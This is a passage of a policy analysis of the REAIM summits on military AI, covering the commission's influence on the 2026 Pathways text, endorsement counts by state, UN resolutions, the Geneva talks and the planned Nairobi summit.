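The best example is paragraph 27, which invites industry to "address design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces proactively". The commission's report advises industry to "address design issues around human-machine interaction, user interfaces, and experiences" in "clear and proactive ways". The sentences are so similar that, unless both came from a third text, whoever drafted paragraph 27 probably consulted the report or a draft of it.

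Paragraph 18 of Pathways, on audit trails and incident reporting, probably also draws on the commission's work, because the commission recommended the same two things in the same order. The commission also advised militaries to update their rules of engagement and their tactics, techniques and procedures for AI, and to hold regular reviews after operations. Paragraphs 19 and 20 of Pathways cover all of these, and none of them appears in the Call or the Blueprint.

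States took up less of the commission's detail. The commission specified what an audit trail must record, including when people intervened, the model's settings, the data used to train and validate it, software patches and the system's outputs. An investigator could use that information to tell whether a bad strike resulted from a faulty update or from a commander's decision. Pathways recommends the trail without listing what goes into it, so a record with much less information would satisfy it.

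Governments also did not adopt the commission's proposal for a legally binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents. The commission modeled the proposal on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents in the 1960s. The commission considered that agreement a success because it dealt with one specific way the two countries could end up in a war neither wanted. The closest provision in Pathways is the voluntary clause on crisis communication.

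### Did the commission make a "direct contribution"?

HCSS, the commission's secretariat, says that Pathways refers to the commission's report and that more than 40 states signed Pathways, "demonstrating the Commission's direct contribution" to international policy. HCSS is assessing a project it ran, and the reference is weak evidence. A host can cite a report out of courtesy, particularly when an earlier host commissioned it. The near-identical wording in paragraph 27 would have been stronger evidence.

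Many of the ideas were also circulating before the commission first met. The Government of the Netherlands' Call to Action already recommended data safeguards from the design phase (10) and close attention to all stages of development, deployment and use (11). REAIM's Blueprint applied responsible use to the "entire life cycle" of military AI. The commission named this approach and added much more detail, but didn't introduce it to the summits.

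Much of the detail was not new either, and an official from any well-organised defence ministry could have suggested paragraph 18. The commission noted that militaries are already familiar with such records and incident reports from systems without AI, and it referred readers to a British defence ministry directive for guidance on auditing AI systems.

The regional consultations are the most important alternative source. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five in 2025, facilitated by UNIDIR, and asked states what they wanted from the next outcome document. According to Afina, many participants wanted practical steps to implement existing principles, and suggestions across the regions included auditing, incident reporting and digital forensics. All three appear in Pathways in some form.

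The consultations may also explain paragraph 21 of Pathways, which RSIS credits to the commission's third recommendation. Some states told UNIDIR that they had no ministry or department clearly responsible for military AI, or that invitations sent to several ministries at once had caused friction between them. The national focal point in paragraph 21 would address this problem.

The two sources can't be fully separated, because some people worked on both. Afina, who wrote up the consultations, and her UNIDIR colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli, who advised on them, both sat in the commission's expert group. UNIDIR (2026) also says it has advised all three host governments since well before 2023. An idea from UNIDIR could have reached Spain through the commission's report, the consultations or direct advice, and it would look much the same in the final text.

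On this evidence, the commission probably supplied a label, some wording and a list of measures for Pathways, which was already moving toward a similar approach. A stronger claim would require dated drafts of Pathways showing which passages Spain wrote or revised after reading the report.

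## Which states endorsed each document

The official list for the Call to Action has 57 names. At least 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, and 45 had endorsed Pathways to Action by July 2026. China endorsed only the Call, while the United States endorsed the Call and the Blueprint but not Pathways to Action.

### Why the counts differ

The Hindu reported in 2023 that more than 60 nations had agreed to the Call. The Dutch government's list has 57 names, including Palestine, which is not a UN member state, and the commission's report gives 58. One late endorsement could explain the difference between the list and the report. The Hindu's higher figure may have included governments that promised support but never confirmed it. The list is better evidence because it names the endorsers.

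South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 61 states supported the 2024 Blueprint, but didn't name them. The commission's report gives the number as 63. Two states probably joined later, since the Blueprint's closing lines invite others to do so (reproduced in Digital Watch Observatory's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024). Press reports name some of the endorsers, including the United States (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*).

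In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 attending states signed on the closing day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had reached 45 by July. Comparing the closing-day count of 35 with 61 therefore overstates the fall in endorsements.

| | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
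| First count | over 60 | 61 | 35 |
| Later counts | 57 (official list), 58 (commission) | 63 (commission) | 40 (late February), 45 (July) |
| States attending | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsers as a share of attendance | 71% (57) | 64% (61) | 53% (45) |

The percentages are approximate, because a state can endorse without attending. They still suggest that support was already weakening in Seoul, even though the total rose. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported that 96 countries took part, so about 35 of them did not endorse. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* put the number that did not endorse at roughly 30. In The Hague, 23 participating countries did not endorse.

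### Who left and who joined

South Korea's announcement named no states, so a full comparison is possible only between 2023 and 2026.

| Endorsed | States |
|---|---|
| Both (33) | Armenia, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom |
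| 2023 only (24) | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Estonia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Palestine, Poland, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, Tunisia, United States, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
| 2026 only (12) | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

NATO members and Arab League states account for the whole net loss of 12 endorsers. Of today's 32 NATO members, 29 endorsed the Call in 2023 and 24 endorsed Pathways in 2026. The eight that did not endorse Pathways are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Eight Arab League states endorsed the Call, but only Morocco endorsed Pathways. Each document also had 20 endorsers from outside these two groups, though not the same 20. China, Malaysia and Rwanda were among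 the states that endorsed only the Call, and Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine were among those that endorsed only Pathways.

The comparison can't show when a state dropped out. China had done so by 2024. Poland and Qatar may each have dropped out by then too, or may have endorsed the Blueprint before dropping out.

### What the absent states have said

Governments seldom explain why they haven't endorsed a summit document, but they do explain their votes at the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, and the debates on them are the best evidence of what the states that didn't endorse the summit documents object to.

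The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It led to the Secretary-General's 2025 report. The second, resolution 80/58, passed in December 2025 and convened three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United Nations recorded 167 votes for it. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

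Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported the first resolution. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the US delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but that Washington welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, so this objection does not explain why the United States did not endorse Pathways three months later.

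The change of administration in January 2025 is the more likely cause, because the United States also stopped work on its own initiative. At the first REAIM summit, it had launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments. Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026) recounts that endorsing states met once in 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The new administration then paused all of this work. Even so, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role.

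China is on the Dutch list of endorsers for 2023, and Lee's report from Seoul also counted it among the Call's endorsers, so Dawn's report is wrong to say that China stayed out of both earlier documents. China's reasons for leaving can only be inferred. The Blueprint's nuclear clause is an unlikely reason, since China's president accepted its main idea soon afterwards. A preference for the UN is more likely, since China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the Geneva talks and supported a new UN process there. Just Security still expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its current military advantages.

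Russia is not on the Dutch list of states that endorsed the Call, and claims that it endorsed it are wrong. Just Security reports that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia voted against both resolutions and told the disarmament committee that the second promoted an exclusively Western approach. It also objected that two paragraphs favoured "non-inclusive" formats, above all the REAIM summits. The committee voted on those paragraphs separately, and the transcript records no votes against either. Russia had said it would abstain on them.

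Israel and India are missing from both the 2023 and 2026 lists. Israel voted against resolution 80/58. India voted for it but abstained on two paragraphs that apply international human rights law to military AI, because it does not accept obligations under that law in armed conflict. The Blueprint also refers to human rights law (7), so India may have objected to the summit texts for the same reason. The United States raised this objection in 2025, a year after endorsing the Blueprint.

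Endorsement is an imperfect indicator of how willing a state is to limit military AI. Mexico is on neither list, but it voted for the resolution and complained that the sponsors had resisted clear references to significant human control. It also disliked the repeated use of "responsible", since states had not agreed on what the word means. Egypt, also on neither list, wanted firmer language on human control too. A government may therefore stay out because it considers a text too weak. Iran objected to "responsible" for the opposite reason, because it thought the word tended to restrict access to the technology.

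### Why fewer states endorsed in 2026

Delegates and other attendees at the summit, who were not speaking officially for their governments, told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS attributes this tension to the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

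The lists partly support this explanation. Poland and the Baltic states rely heavily on American protection against Russia, and they may not have wanted to sign a military text that Washington had declined. But Finland, Norway and Romania also depend on that protection, and they endorsed Pathways. Denmark, the country most directly involved in the Greenland dispute, endorsed it too, as did Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, which are American allies in Asia. A quarrel between Washington and Europe also does not explain why Tunisia or Yemen dropped out.

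RSIS also blames the summit's delay, which it believes made the process lose momentum. A delay of some months is not in itself a reason to refuse a text, and 85 states still came. A summit in autumn 2025 would have faced the same American administration. The delay probably mattered because it moved the summit to a time when the Greenland dispute was most heated.

Afina told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. A small defence ministry, for example, might hesitate to promise audit trails, tests for each use and a national focal point. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a different worry, a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia, could well reason this way. The more demanding text of Pathways probably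 put off some governments, but its recommendations are voluntary and heavily qualified. Ukraine endorsed it in the middle of a war with Russia, even though it had the most to lose from limits on military AI. Ghana, Senegal and Panama also endorsed it, and none of them has a large defence bureaucracy.

Some observers think the UN resolutions drew support away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. Whatever the sponsors intended, a government could still decide that a UN process made the summit texts unnecessary.

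The UN vote is some evidence for this possibility. Of the 24 that endorsed in 2023 but not in 2026, only the United States voted against resolution 80/58, and none abstained. (Palestine has no vote.) Most of the others have therefore not turned against international discussion of military AI. The vote doesn't prove that they prefer the UN, since agreeing to three days of talks commits a government to much less than endorsing recommendations for its own armed forces.

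Slow paperwork may also explain some of the gap, because ten states joined the Spanish list after the closing day. None of these explanations is particularly convincing for the seven Arab states that dropped out, which make up more than half of the net loss.

### The Geneva talks

The informal exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. Under the mandate published by UNODA, states were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and new proposals for norms, and next steps. The Netherlands had presented the talks as part of a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint, since some states were ready to move quickly and others were still working out national positions.

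The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants heard about systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. They considered responses ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

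According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

Russia said it could accept a dialogue based on consensus, and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum. The choice was awkward because the United States had blocked an agenda item on emerging technologies there earlier in the year. Unlike the General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, the Commission works by consensus, so Russia and the United States would each have a veto. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make both countries more willing to take part.

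Many states found it harder to decide whether to commit to a second process because they first wanted to know what would happen to the autonomous-weapons talks, and the Assembly's disarmament committee met in October, a month before the conference that would decide. That conference agreed to hold more talks and develop regulations by 2028, but made no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russian opposition weakened the result. Small delegations will have to follow these talks alongside REAIM and the broader discussions of military AI due in Geneva from 2027.

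### Nairobi

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced the fourth REAIM summit on behalf of the defence minister, Soipan Tuya, at a conference that followed the June talks. Some had expected A Coruña to be the last. Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, describes Kenya as the first host from Africa and from the Global South. In July, Harjani gave the summit's dates as 7–8 April 2027, but in October Kenya's Ministry of Defence gave them as 14–15 April in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*.

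Kenya, South Korea and the Netherlands have held an event at the UN in New York that the ministry called a precursor to the summit. Thigo chaired the preparations. According to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026), the summit will focus on putting commitments into practice, including by building national capabilities and preparing institutions. Kenya can draw on its experience convening the African consultations in 2024 and 2025.

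Harjani argues that the summit should stop treating an outcome document as its main aim, and suggests three alternatives. States could form working groups to write guidelines on particular problems, set up a permanent platform for engaging companies, or expand the regional consultations so that they also build capacity. REAIM would then handle technical questions that don't suit the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI systems or how AI affects commanders' decisions. Just Security also argues that the summit needs a distinct purpose now that Geneva is becoming a centre for military AI discussions, and suggests giving countries in the Global South better access to the companies that develop the technology.

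Harjani also gives a reason to keep the documents. Unlike the UN report and the Geneva talks, they have identified specific points on which states agree. They also show publicly which governments have accepted those points, which a working group's guidelines might not. Working groups can also be fragile, as those under the Political Declaration proved to be when a single government lost interest.

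Kenya could do both by leaving Pathways open for more endorsements and using the summit to help states carry it out. This would avoid negotiating a fourth text, which might attract even fewer supporters. Neither the ministry's October statement nor Thigo's remarks to Capital FM mention a new document.
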